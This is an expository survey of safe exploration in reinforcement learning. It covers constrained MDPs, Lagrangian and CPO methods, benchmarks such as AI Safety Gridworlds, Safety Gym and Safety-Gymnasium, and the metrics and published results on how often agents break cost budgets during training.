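# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: how far constraints have been tested in complex, high-dimensional environments

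## What safe exploration asks for, and what would count as a test

Safe exploration is the problem of keeping a reinforcement learning agent from doing harm while it learns by trial and error. Researchers have tested safety constraints many times in complex, high-dimensional environments, using simulated robots, video games and some real machines. But most of these tests took place in simulation, and in most of them the designers supplied the signal that marks danger and allowed the agent a certain amount of harm.

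Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. At each step the agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from a starting state until the task ends or resets. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so to find it the agent must sometimes try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. This is called exploration.

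The simplest way to explore is to act at random on a small fraction of steps, as an agent using the epsilon-greedy rule does. R-max instead treats untried actions as if they were promising, so the agent tries them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that neither method tries to avoid dangerous situations. It suggested that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan over many steps, could do more harm than random actions. The worst result in an Atari game is a lower score, but a robot helicopter can hit the ground or damage property, and some mistakes destroy the agent or leave it in a state it cannot escape.

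For a long time this mattered little in practice, because most of the successes of reinforcement learning came in simulators, where a crash does no real damage. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected this to change because simulators of human behaviour or of very complex systems may never be good enough, and training would then have to move into the real world. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a robot that learns quickly by crashing over and over as an example of what would be unacceptable there.

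### The problem as posed in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sets out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed machine learning systems. One of them, covered in Section 6, is safe exploration. The paper's running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The AI company OpenAI, where some of the co-authors worked, put the problem more briefly in its announcement of the paper, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), asking whether an agent can learn to navigate an environment without ever falling off a ledge. Read literally, "ever" rules out even the first fall, which an ordinary agent would learn from.

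Engineers who train agents on real machines often deal with this by hand-coding responses to known dangers. Amodei and colleagues described a robot helicopter that, whenever it gets too close to the ground, overrides the learning policy with a fixed collision-avoidance sequence, such as spinning its propellers to gain altitude. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in far more ways, and writing a rule for each is unlikely to be feasible. Yet it often takes very little knowledge to see which option is risky. Someone who wants to learn about tigers doesn't need to be an expert to know that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger.

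The 2016 problem requires the agent to avoid serious harm while it learns, and to do so even when its designers have not foreseen every danger.

Amodei and colleagues described six approaches to safe exploration, most of which had already been the subject of some research. One is to change the agent's objective from maximising average total reward to optimising the worst case, keeping the probability of a very bad result small, or penalising variance. A second is to start from expert demonstrations, so that the agent needs less exploration and stays close to behaviour known to work. A third is to have the agent explore in a simulator, learn to recognise danger there, and then act more conservatively in the real world. They added that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, since a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations.

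The other three routes limit what the agent may do while it explores. In bounded exploration, the designers know a region in which even the worst action is recoverable, and the agent may act freely inside it. A quadcopter high above the ground can explore this way because a person or another policy has time to rescue it. Trusted policy oversight requires a model of the environment and a policy that the designers already trust, and it permits only actions from which that policy could recover. For example, the aircraft may dive as long as the trusted policy could still pull it out. Human oversight means checking doubtful actions with a person. An agent may explore too much, or too fast, for people to keep up, so it has to judge well which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

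They also suggested measuring progress with a suite of toy environments in which an unwary agent would cause catastrophes, but with enough pattern to them that a clever agent could predict and avoid them. Autonomous helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already did this to some extent, but the dangers in a single test may be peculiar to it, and an agent can overfit to them. The suite would therefore have to be broad, with conceptually distinct pitfalls and both physical and abstract catastrophes. The eventual goal was a single architecture that could learn to avoid catastrophe in every environment of the suite, which is a much stricter test than good behaviour in one task with one kind of hazard.

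### Why some knowledge has to come first

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other (ergodicity), so every mistake is reversible and nothing is truly dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) worked out what happens without this assumption.

Cohen and colleagues considered an agent whose behaviour is guaranteed to eventually become as good as the best available in any environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Such an agent can never permanently stop testing alternatives, because some environment that fits everything it has seen so far might give a better reward for an action it no longer takes. Roughly speaking, it must try everything infinitely often. If it keeps getting opportunities to do something that has at least some fixed chance of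 destroying it, it will therefore be destroyed with probability 1. Otherwise, the opportunities must eventually stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position incapacitated, on the grounds that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action earns close to the maximum reward for ever. An agent that has fallen into a trap still meets the guarantee, because even the best possible policy would do just as badly from inside the trap.

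The theorem covers an agent that acts over infinite time and rules out nothing in advance, so it does not apply to a robot whose builders have programmed it to treat stairs as a hazard. It shows that curiosity and a guarantee of eventual success are not enough for safety in a world with irreversible mistakes. Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Its long-run performance at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

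Practical methods face a similar limit. According to *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), no method can guarantee that an agent keeps a hard limit at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the environment responds to its actions. Five of the six routes from 2016 supply such knowledge through demonstrations, a simulator, a known safe region, a trusted policy or a person. The sixth, changing the objective, alters how the agent weighs bad outcomes but gives it no information about where they occur. It is therefore worth asking, for any later success, who supplied the knowledge and how much.

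### The island in the gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, was the first suite of environments to include a dedicated test of safe exploration among other AI safety problems. Each environment is a deliberately small grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, on which the agent moves left, right, up or down. In the safe exploration test, called island navigation, a robot has to cross an island to a goal cell. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. The robot is not waterproof, so if it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends.

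The agent also receives a safety signal, which is its distance to the nearest water cell, counted in horizontal and vertical moves. The agent is meant to keep this distance above zero at all times, including during learning. An agent that used the signal would have enough information to do this, because the distance falls as the agent approaches the water, before any harm occurs.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for 1 million steps each. They repeated the training with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow began by acting entirely at random and reduced the share of random actions to 1% over the first 900,000 steps. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times, even though the grid was no larger than a chessboard. With a real robot, that would have meant more than 100 broken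 machines.

The result is a baseline and is not evidence against constrained methods, since neither agent had any mechanism for using the safety signal. It does show how unsafely an agent can behave while learning a good final policy. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that the grids leave out every problem that comes from complexity, and they suggested three-dimensional worlds with physics as the next step. Other researchers have since taken that step. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) describe a field that has moved from two-dimensional grids to physics-based control and learning from images.

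### How a constraint enters the mathematics

Most of these later tests share one formal model, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward. A CMDP adds one or more costs. A cost is a separate number that the environment gives the agent when something unsafe happens, and each cost has a budget. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

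$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k,$$

where

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c_i(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c_i$ is the $i$-th cost and $d_i$ its budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later steps count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the episodes the policy $\pi$ might produce.

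Ray and colleagues proposed constraints as the standard way to specify safe exploration problems. They saw two faults in the obvious alternative, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. First, the designer has to guess the size of the penalty and cannot check the guess before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to behave unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty at best makes the finished policy safe, and does not address the requirement to be safe throughout training. With a constraint, the designer states the acceptable level of harm directly.

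Critics reply that constraints only move the problem, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward would. Ray and colleagues accepted that costs need specifying, but argued that people could teach an agent costs in the same ways they teach it rewards. They also argued that a cost probably transfers better between tasks, since a rule against striking humans is useful whatever the robot is building. That is a reasonable hope, but it rests on conjecture. A CMDP also defines only which policies are acceptable, not how to learn one without breaking the constraint during training.

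### Three standards of safety

Researchers use the word "safe" for at least three different achievements.

The weakest standard is safety after training. Only the finished policy has to respect the limit, and violations during training don't count. This is sensible for an agent that learns in a simulator and is deployed afterwards. Tomilin and colleagues used this standard for their main results, judging each method by its final policy and reporting violations during training separately.

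The middle standard is safety on average during training. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write it as $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ for every training episode $n$, where $\pi_n$ is the policy in use and $d$ is the cost budget. They allow the agent to perform its task poorly while it learns, but not to exceed the budget in any episode by this measure. Ray and colleagues used a looser measure, the cost rate, which is total training cost divided by the number of training steps. If the cost rate times the average episode length is below the budget, the average training episode was within budget. They conceded that a very long run can have a low cost rate despite high costs early on.

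A limit on average cost is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of collision, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a delivery robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step in contact with an obstacle. One policy spends 10 steps in contact in every episode. Another avoids contact in 90% of episodes and spends 100 steps in contact in each of the rest. The expected cost is 10 under both policies, but the chance of a collision in a given episode is 100% under the first and 10% under the second. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore caps the chance of any violation at 1%. With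 a budget of 25, the figure Tomilin and colleagues used, the inequality no longer limits that chance, and where each unsafe step costs 1, a policy can count as safe with almost 25 of them in every episode.

The strictest standard is no violation ever. The limit becomes a state-wise constraint, one that must hold at every step:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[c(s_t, a_t) \le w\big] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ and every policy used in training,}$$

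with $w$ as the highest cost allowed at a single step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A good average is no use to a glass that has already hit the floor. They describe two ways to meet this standard. In the first, the designers mark out a set of policies they know to be safe, and the method pulls the agent back whenever it leaves the set, which takes a great deal of prior knowledge. In the second, the agent starts from one safe policy and widens its range only when it has gathered enough information to confirm that the wider range is safe. This takes less knowledge, but Zhao and colleagues judge it the more conservative of the two in how it explores.

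Two papers report that existing methods often fall short of the two stricter standards. Wendl and colleagues find that methods with theoretical guarantees often scale poorly to complex tasks, while methods that scale typically fail to keep the agent safe during learning. Mestres and colleagues likewise write that the common constrained methods generally do not guarantee that the agent respects its constraints throughout learning. Both groups were introducing their own methods and had reason to stress the gap, though the impossibility result above gives some reason to expect one.

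### What makes an environment complex

"High-dimensional" means that the agent has many observation or action variables. A high-dimensional test can still be simple in other ways, so it helps to distinguish several kinds of complexity.

Environments differ most visibly in the size of the observation. A gridworld agent reads at most 100 cells. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, none of them labelled "hazard", so the agent has to learn to recognise danger before it can avoid it. Tomilin and colleagues, who used images of this size, concluded that learning safe policies from pixels remains largely unsolved.

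Environments also differ in how many actuators the agent controls. The island robot chooses among four moves. Walker, a simulated two-legged robot common in reinforcement learning research, has 17 state variables and 6 action variables. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it as relatively high-dimensional and beyond the reach of most safety filters that compute the states from which an agent can still stay safe. A method that divided each of the 17 state variables into ten intervals, for example, would have $10^{17}$ cells to check. The four-legged robot in Safety Gym, the benchmark that Ray and colleagues built, has 12 controls, three in each leg.

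Episode length matters too, because small risks accumulate. If each step carries an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 10% over 100 steps, the longest episode the gridworlds allow, and 63% over 1,000 steps. In a longer task, the fatal decision may also come well before the harm, as when an aircraft enters a dive it can no longer pull out of.

Environments also differ in the variety of their hazards. Island navigation has only water, while CRAX has five types of constraint, on hazardous objects or areas, speed, height, forbidden contact with the ground, and leaving the permitted region. *CAPSafe* (2026) is a text-based benchmark that tests the safety judgement of embodied agents but does not train them by reinforcement learning. It covers 41 causes of hazard and acknowledges that it may omit rare ones.

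Hazards that nobody listed are the hardest kind to test, and they are the reason Amodei and colleagues gave for wanting something better than hand-written rules. A benchmark's cost signal covers only the dangers its designers thought of. A good score shows that the agent can heed a warning, but not that it can avoid dangers it isn't warned about, even if the benchmark uses larger images or a robot with more joints. To test that, an experimenter would have to leave some hazards out of the signal and count the harm they cause, starting from the agent's first action. Leike and colleagues built a hidden score of this sort for a neighbouring problem, unwanted side effects. The agent sees only its reward, while a hidden performance function deducts 10 points for a box pushed into a corner. In island navigation, their safe exploration environment, the hidden score is identical to the visible reward,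 and the agent always knows how far it is from the water.

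## Cost budgets in simulated robot tasks

Most tests of constraints in high-dimensional environments give a simulated robot a task and a cost budget. Researchers still compare new methods with two older ones, Lagrangian training and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Both can produce a final policy that roughly stays within budget in the easier tasks, but neither method reliably keeps the agent within budget during training. The usual budget also allows a great many unsafe steps.

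### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

A Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward. Unlike a fixed penalty, its weight changes during training. Ray and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi_\theta) - d\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's neural network, $\lambda$ is the penalty weight and $d$ is the cost budget. If the policy exceeds its budget, the bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ can make the whole expression as low as one likes. If the policy is within budget, the lowest value comes from $\lambda = 0$, and only the reward counts. The best solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those that keep the budget.

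In practice the program repeats three steps:

1. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and measures the average cost.
2. It updates the policy, scoring each action by $A_r - \lambda A_c$. The reward advantage $A_r$ is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average behaviour in the same state, and the cost advantage $A_c$ is the same comparison for cost.
3. It updates the weight. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the rule as

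$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight moves.

Suppose the budget is 25, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the weight starts at 0.5. A policy with an average cost of 75 raises the weight to 1.0. If the next policy costs 45, the weight rises again, to 1.2, although the cost is already falling. If the cost then drops to 15, the weight falls only to 1.1, so the agent stays more cautious than it needs to be. Eventually the weight gets so low that the reward from unsafe behaviour outweighs the penalty again, and the cycle can repeat.

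This delay is the method's main weakness during training, because the weight rises only after a policy has gone over budget and done harm. Achiam and colleagues point out that only the final policy of a successful run is expected to satisfy the constraint. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) add that the common version of the method has no theoretical guarantee of satisfying it. The method is nevertheless simple and popular. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) still trains policies by default with PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the adjustable penalty with the widely used learning algorithm PPO.

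### Limiting each policy update

CPO was an attempt to keep every policy within budget, including the intermediate ones. It extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that allows only small changes to the policy at each update. The reason for small changes is that the agent's data come from its current policy, and they are a poor guide to how a very different policy would perform. CPO adds a limit on the predicted cost. Its update is

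$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d \quad\text{and}\quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The first line selects actions with a high reward advantage in the states that the current policy visits. The first condition estimates the new policy's cost as the current cost plus the change that the new actions would make in those same states. In the second condition, $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\delta$ is the largest divergence allowed. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region.

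The cost estimate can be wrong, because a policy that acts differently also ends up in different states. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the error:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. An $\epsilon$ of only 0.1 would then allow an excess of 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode can never exceed 100, so in that case the theorem rules out nothing.

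The program also has to approximate the update. It treats reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters, solves that simpler problem, and then shortens the step until its sampled estimates satisfy both conditions. If the policy is over budget and no permitted step would bring it back within budget, the program takes a step that only reduces cost, without regard to reward. CPO, too, therefore sometimes corrects a violation only after it has happened.

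Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) worked well in its original tests. The robots were a point that slides on a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid with 102 state variables and 10 controls. In one task the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area, and in the other it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO brought the cost almost straight to the limit, while a Lagrangian baseline often overshot or undershot it. With the baseline, the ant stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty weight could be adjusted. Starting with a weight of 1,000 kept the point robot safe but could substantially reduce its reward.

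Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties on the ant. With a penalty of 1, it incurred huge costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. This supports the argument that a designer can't easily guess the right penalty in advance. In most of these experiments, however, the cost included a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, which helped the agents by giving them earlier warning than the cost alone would have.

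### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, repeated the comparison in 2019 on a harder set of tasks, Safety Gym. It has three robots. Point moves on a plane with one control for turning and one for driving, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot can be tasked with reaching a series of goal positions, pressing a series of buttons or pushing a box to a series of goals.

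The dangers are circular hazard areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, buttons that the robot should not press at that moment, and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has three versions, with no dangers, some dangers or many. This makes 27 environments, 18 of which have constraints. The layout changes randomly at the start of each episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one safe route.

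In Safety Gym, the designers supply most of the knowledge about danger. The environment assigns a cost of 1 at every step on which the robot does something unsafe. The robot also has simulated distance sensors, each of which detects only one kind of object, so it never has to work out whether an object ahead is a goal or a hazard, as an agent with only a camera image would. Safety Gym tests whether an agent can learn to use the costs and sensor readings to avoid danger while it controls a body and crosses unfamiliar layouts.

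Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times in each environment with a budget of 25 per episode. They expressed the results relative to PPO without any constraint:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
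| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

Return is the total reward per episode at the end of training. Violation is the amount by which the final policy's average cost exceeds the budget, and cost rate measures cost over all of training. The Lagrangian methods nearly kept within the budget but lost two thirds or more of the return. CPO kept most of the return, but its violation was 59% of PPO's.

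Ray and colleagues acknowledged that this reversed the earlier result. They attributed the reversal to approximation errors in CPO, which they said matter more in harder environments. They had also left out the learned danger estimate used in the original experiments, and they warned that their hand-tuned settings might not show any of the algorithms at its best. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends a good deal on the task and the implementation.

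Results differed sharply between robots, which the averages don't show. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's return with almost no excess cost. With Doggo, the most complex robot, the Lagrangian methods stayed within budget by achieving almost nothing, with returns of 0.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.054 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Doggo can learn to walk and do its tasks without constraints, so the robot itself was not the obstacle. CPO earned about half of PPO's return with Doggo, but its excess cost was 1.065, slightly worse than with no constraint.

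### How many unsafe steps fit in the budget

Each episode in these experiments lasts 1,000 steps, and Point and Car train for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. At a budget of 25 per episode, a run may contain

$$25 \times 10{,}000 = 250{,}000$$

unsafe steps, and its average training episode will still be within budget. Doggo trains for 100 million steps, so its allowance is 2.5 million. In both cases this is one unsafe step in every 40, or a cost rate of 0.025.

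A single mistake can account for many unsafe steps. A robot that takes 25 steps to cross one hazard area, for example, incurs a cost of 25. But hitting a moving object incurs a cost of 1, however hard the impact. If only one unsafe step in a thousand caused an injury, a Point run that met its budget exactly would cause 250 injuries. By comparison, the gridworld agents that walked into the water more than 100 times in a million steps had no constraint. A budget of this size suits research in a simulator, but meeting it is much easier than avoiding harm in the sense of the 2016 problem.

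The relative figures in the table don't show whether the runs met even this target. In any one environment, a relative cost rate of 0.245 would meet the target only if unconstrained PPO had an actual cost rate of about 0.1 or less.

Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate because it counts every unsafe event in training, including costs below the budget, and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They recognised that the choice was open to dispute, and one caveat they gave is that a run whose costs vary widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one. For example, an agent that takes 25 unsafe steps in each of 10,000 episodes has the same cost rate, 0.025, as one that takes 500 in each of 500 episodes and none in the other 9,500.

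Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that separates long stretches of danger from brief ones. For each episode $\tau$ in a batch $D$, they take the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, $n_\tau$, and divide it by the episode's length, $\ell_\tau$. They then take the highest value in the batch and average over batches:

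$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{n_\tau}{\ell_\tau}\Big].$$

The expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) metric is computed separately for each third of training. In the experiments, only the highest tenth of the values are averaged.

Two algorithms that learn from stored experience were compared on a task where a point robot must circle without leaving a safe area. SAC-Lagrangian uses the adjustable penalty described above, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes. WCSAC took fewer unsafe steps overall, with a cost rate of 0.18 against 0.33 for SAC-Lagrangian. But in the last third of training its EMCC was 0.64 against 0.21, meaning that in its worst episodes the robot stayed in danger without a break for well over half the time. Neither final policy came close to meeting the cost budget of 25.

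Eckel and colleagues also use the measure to argue that SAC-Lagrangian explored this task more safely than TRPO-Lagrangian, which had a cost rate of 0.17. That comparison is weaker because each TRPO-Lagrangian batch contained 20 episodes and each SAC-Lagrangian batch only one, and the worst of 20 episodes will usually be worse than a single episode.

In a task where a point robot had to reach goals, CPO's final policies were less safe than its cost rate during training suggested. That rate was 0.01, well under the target of 0.025, but the final policies had an average cost of 42.6 and earned slightly negative returns.

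### More robots and more kinds of constraint

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds and extends Safety Gym. It adds ant and racing-car robots, tasks for several agents at once, robot hands that throw and catch a ball, and tasks where the only input is camera images. In other added tasks, the robot earns reward for running fast but incurs a cost above a speed limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which tests a method for hard constraints on the same benchmark, lists the other sources of cost as touching hazards, displacing them and leaving a safe region.

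Speed limits were the easier kind of constraint. The robot has to learn one rule about its own speed, and the rule is the same in every episode. A simulated ant trained with PPO and no constraint had a cost 38 times the budget. PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost to 22% of the budget and kept 54% of the reward. Ji and colleagues report that, over all the speed tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%.

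The 20 navigation tasks, where layouts vary, were harder. The final PPO-Lagrangian policy was within budget in 14 of them and the final CPO policy in 8, but many of these policies accomplished little. Each method stayed within budget and earned at least half of unconstrained PPO's reward in only 3 of the 20 tasks. Half is an arbitrary threshold, and some of PPO's reward may be out of reach for any safe policy, but 3 of 20 is still low for tasks in which the environment signals every danger.

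These figures describe final policies. Ji and colleagues found that, during training, PPO-Lagrangian swung further than CPO towards both strongly unsafe and overly cautious behaviour. One remedy is a PID controller, a method from control engineering. The ordinary update sets the penalty only by adding up past excesses over the cost budget. A PID controller also reacts to the size of the present excess and how fast it is changing, so it can raise the penalty sooner. Ji and colleagues found that the PID variant spent less of its training in the strongly unsafe range, with similar rewards.

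Zhao and colleagues built GUARD to cover a wider range of robots, including the drones and arms that Safety Gym lacks. It supports 11 robots, 7 kinds of task and 8 kinds of constraint. Its eight algorithms share the same TRPO core, network size and training procedure, so a difference in results between two of them should come from how they handle safety. That is hard to establish when each algorithm has its own code and tuning.

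### Limiting the worst step

All of the budgets above apply to a total. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (SCPO) instead limits the highest cost at any step of an episode. A separate constraint for every step would be too expensive to compute, so the method keeps a running record $M_t$ of the highest cost so far and counts only increases in it:

$$D_t = \max\big(c(s_t, a_t) - M_t,\; 0\big).$$

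If the costs in an episode are 0, 1, 0, 3 and 2, the increases in the highest cost so far are 0, 1, 0, 2 and 0. They add up to 3, the highest single cost. Because the highest cost can be written as a sum, the method can limit it in much the same way as CPO limits total cost.

When every unsafe step has a cost of exactly 1, as in Safety Gym, the highest cost in an episode is 1 if anything unsafe happened and 0 otherwise. The average of this highest cost across episodes is therefore the probability of an unsafe episode. A limit of 0.01 means at most one unsafe episode in a hundred, which is much closer to what people usually mean by safe than an allowance of 25 unsafe steps. However, the guarantee still concerns an average and depends on estimates from samples, so it doesn't rule out any particular accident.

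*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) introduced a successor to SCPO that aims to stay within the limit with high probability, and compared it with eleven other algorithms on a point robot among pillars. With one pillar, SCPO's cost rate in training was 0.0006, 60% lower than the 0.0015 for unconstrained TRPO. With four pillars, it was 0.0042, about 26% lower than TRPO's 0.0057. The successor performed about as well as SCPO, with rates of 0.0007 and 0.0041. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had rates of 0.0060 and 0.0061 with four pillars, slightly higher than unconstrained TRPO. They improved on unconstrained TRPO with eight pillars, but their cost rates rose to 0.0157 and 0.0114. Even with a point robot, the simplest kind, a few more obstacles raised cost rates in training several times over.

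### Smaller steps near the limit

CPO's cost condition has no effect until an update would cross the limit, so the policy can walk right up to the boundary, where a small estimation error puts it on the wrong side. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, changed the way the algorithm measures the size of an update. In their method, C-TRPO, a change that uses up the remaining budget counts as a bigger change:

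$$\bar{D}_C(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) = \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) + \beta\,\bar{D}_\phi(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The number $\beta$ controls how much the extra term matters. Let $m = d - J_c(\pi_k)$ be the part of the budget that the current policy leaves unused, and $\Delta$ the predicted rise in cost. One version of the extra term is

$$\bar{D}_\phi = \log\frac{m}{m - \Delta} - \frac{\Delta}{m},$$

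which grows without limit as $\Delta$ approaches $m$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, no update may use more than about 13% of the remaining margin. The steps towards the limit therefore get smaller and smaller, and a policy that starts within budget would never go over it if the program could calculate everything exactly.

C-TRPO can't guarantee that a policy stays within its cost budget, because it has to estimate costs from a limited number of episodes. If a policy goes over budget, C-TRPO reduces the cost to 80% of the budget before it pursues reward again. In a separate test, Milosevic and colleagues found that C-TRPO's new measure of distance between policies helped even without this recovery rule.

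They compared ten algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training each five times for 10 million steps. Their measure of harm in training was cost regret, the total excess over all the policies that the run passed through:

$$\sum_{k} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

A hundred policies that each exceed the budget by 10 would give a regret of 1,000. Unlike the cost rate, regret excludes costs within the budget, and a policy that stays under budget can't offset one that exceeds it. The table gives the results for five of the algorithms. PPO-PID is a Lagrangian method with a PID controller, and P3O uses a penalty weight that the designers fix in advance.

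| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | CPO | P3O | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,768 | 1,417 | 1,324 | 11 | 244 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 3,340 | 2,094 | 1,142 | 228 | 105 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 1,299 | 914 | 117 | 0 | 186 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 5,910 | 3,650 | 3,568 | 14 | 1,056 |
| Point, goals | 5,136 | 2,234 | 2,532 | 1,215 | 2,460 |
| Point, pushing | 3,465 | 1,981 | 2,701 | 832 | 2,626 |
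| Racing car, circle | 6,322 | 2,574 | 2,247 | 1,368 | 1,466 |
| Car, buttons | 22,554 | 3,256 | 6,067 | 12,134 | 6,300 |

C-TRPO had far less regret than CPO on three of the four speed tasks and about the same on three of the four navigation tasks. The PID controller had less regret than the ordinary Lagrangian method on every task. The idealised version of C-TRPO is proven safe throughout training, but the working version exceeded the budget at some point in all eight tasks.

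P3O, which uses a fixed penalty, had very little regret on the ant, humanoid and hopper tasks, and its returns were within about 2% of C-TRPO's. A well-chosen fixed penalty can evidently work when the constraint is simple. In navigation, however, P3O's caution lowered its returns. The point robot's return for reaching goals was 5.7, compared with 20.9 under C-TRPO, and the racing car's was 0.9, compared with 30.3.

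No algorithm solved the button task with the Car robot. Only the PID variant and TRPO-Lagrangian finished with an average cost below the usual limit of 25, and their returns were −1.2 and about zero. C-TRPO had a return of 1.0 and a cost of 36.8.

### Training costs in the 2026 results

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, found that both ordinary and PID Lagrangian methods still oscillate and often violate their constraints, partly because the penalty responds late. They replaced the penalty's update rule with active disturbance rejection control, an engineering method that estimates unexpected influences on a system and compensates for them. This reduced the number of violations by up to 74%, their size by 89% and average costs by 67%.

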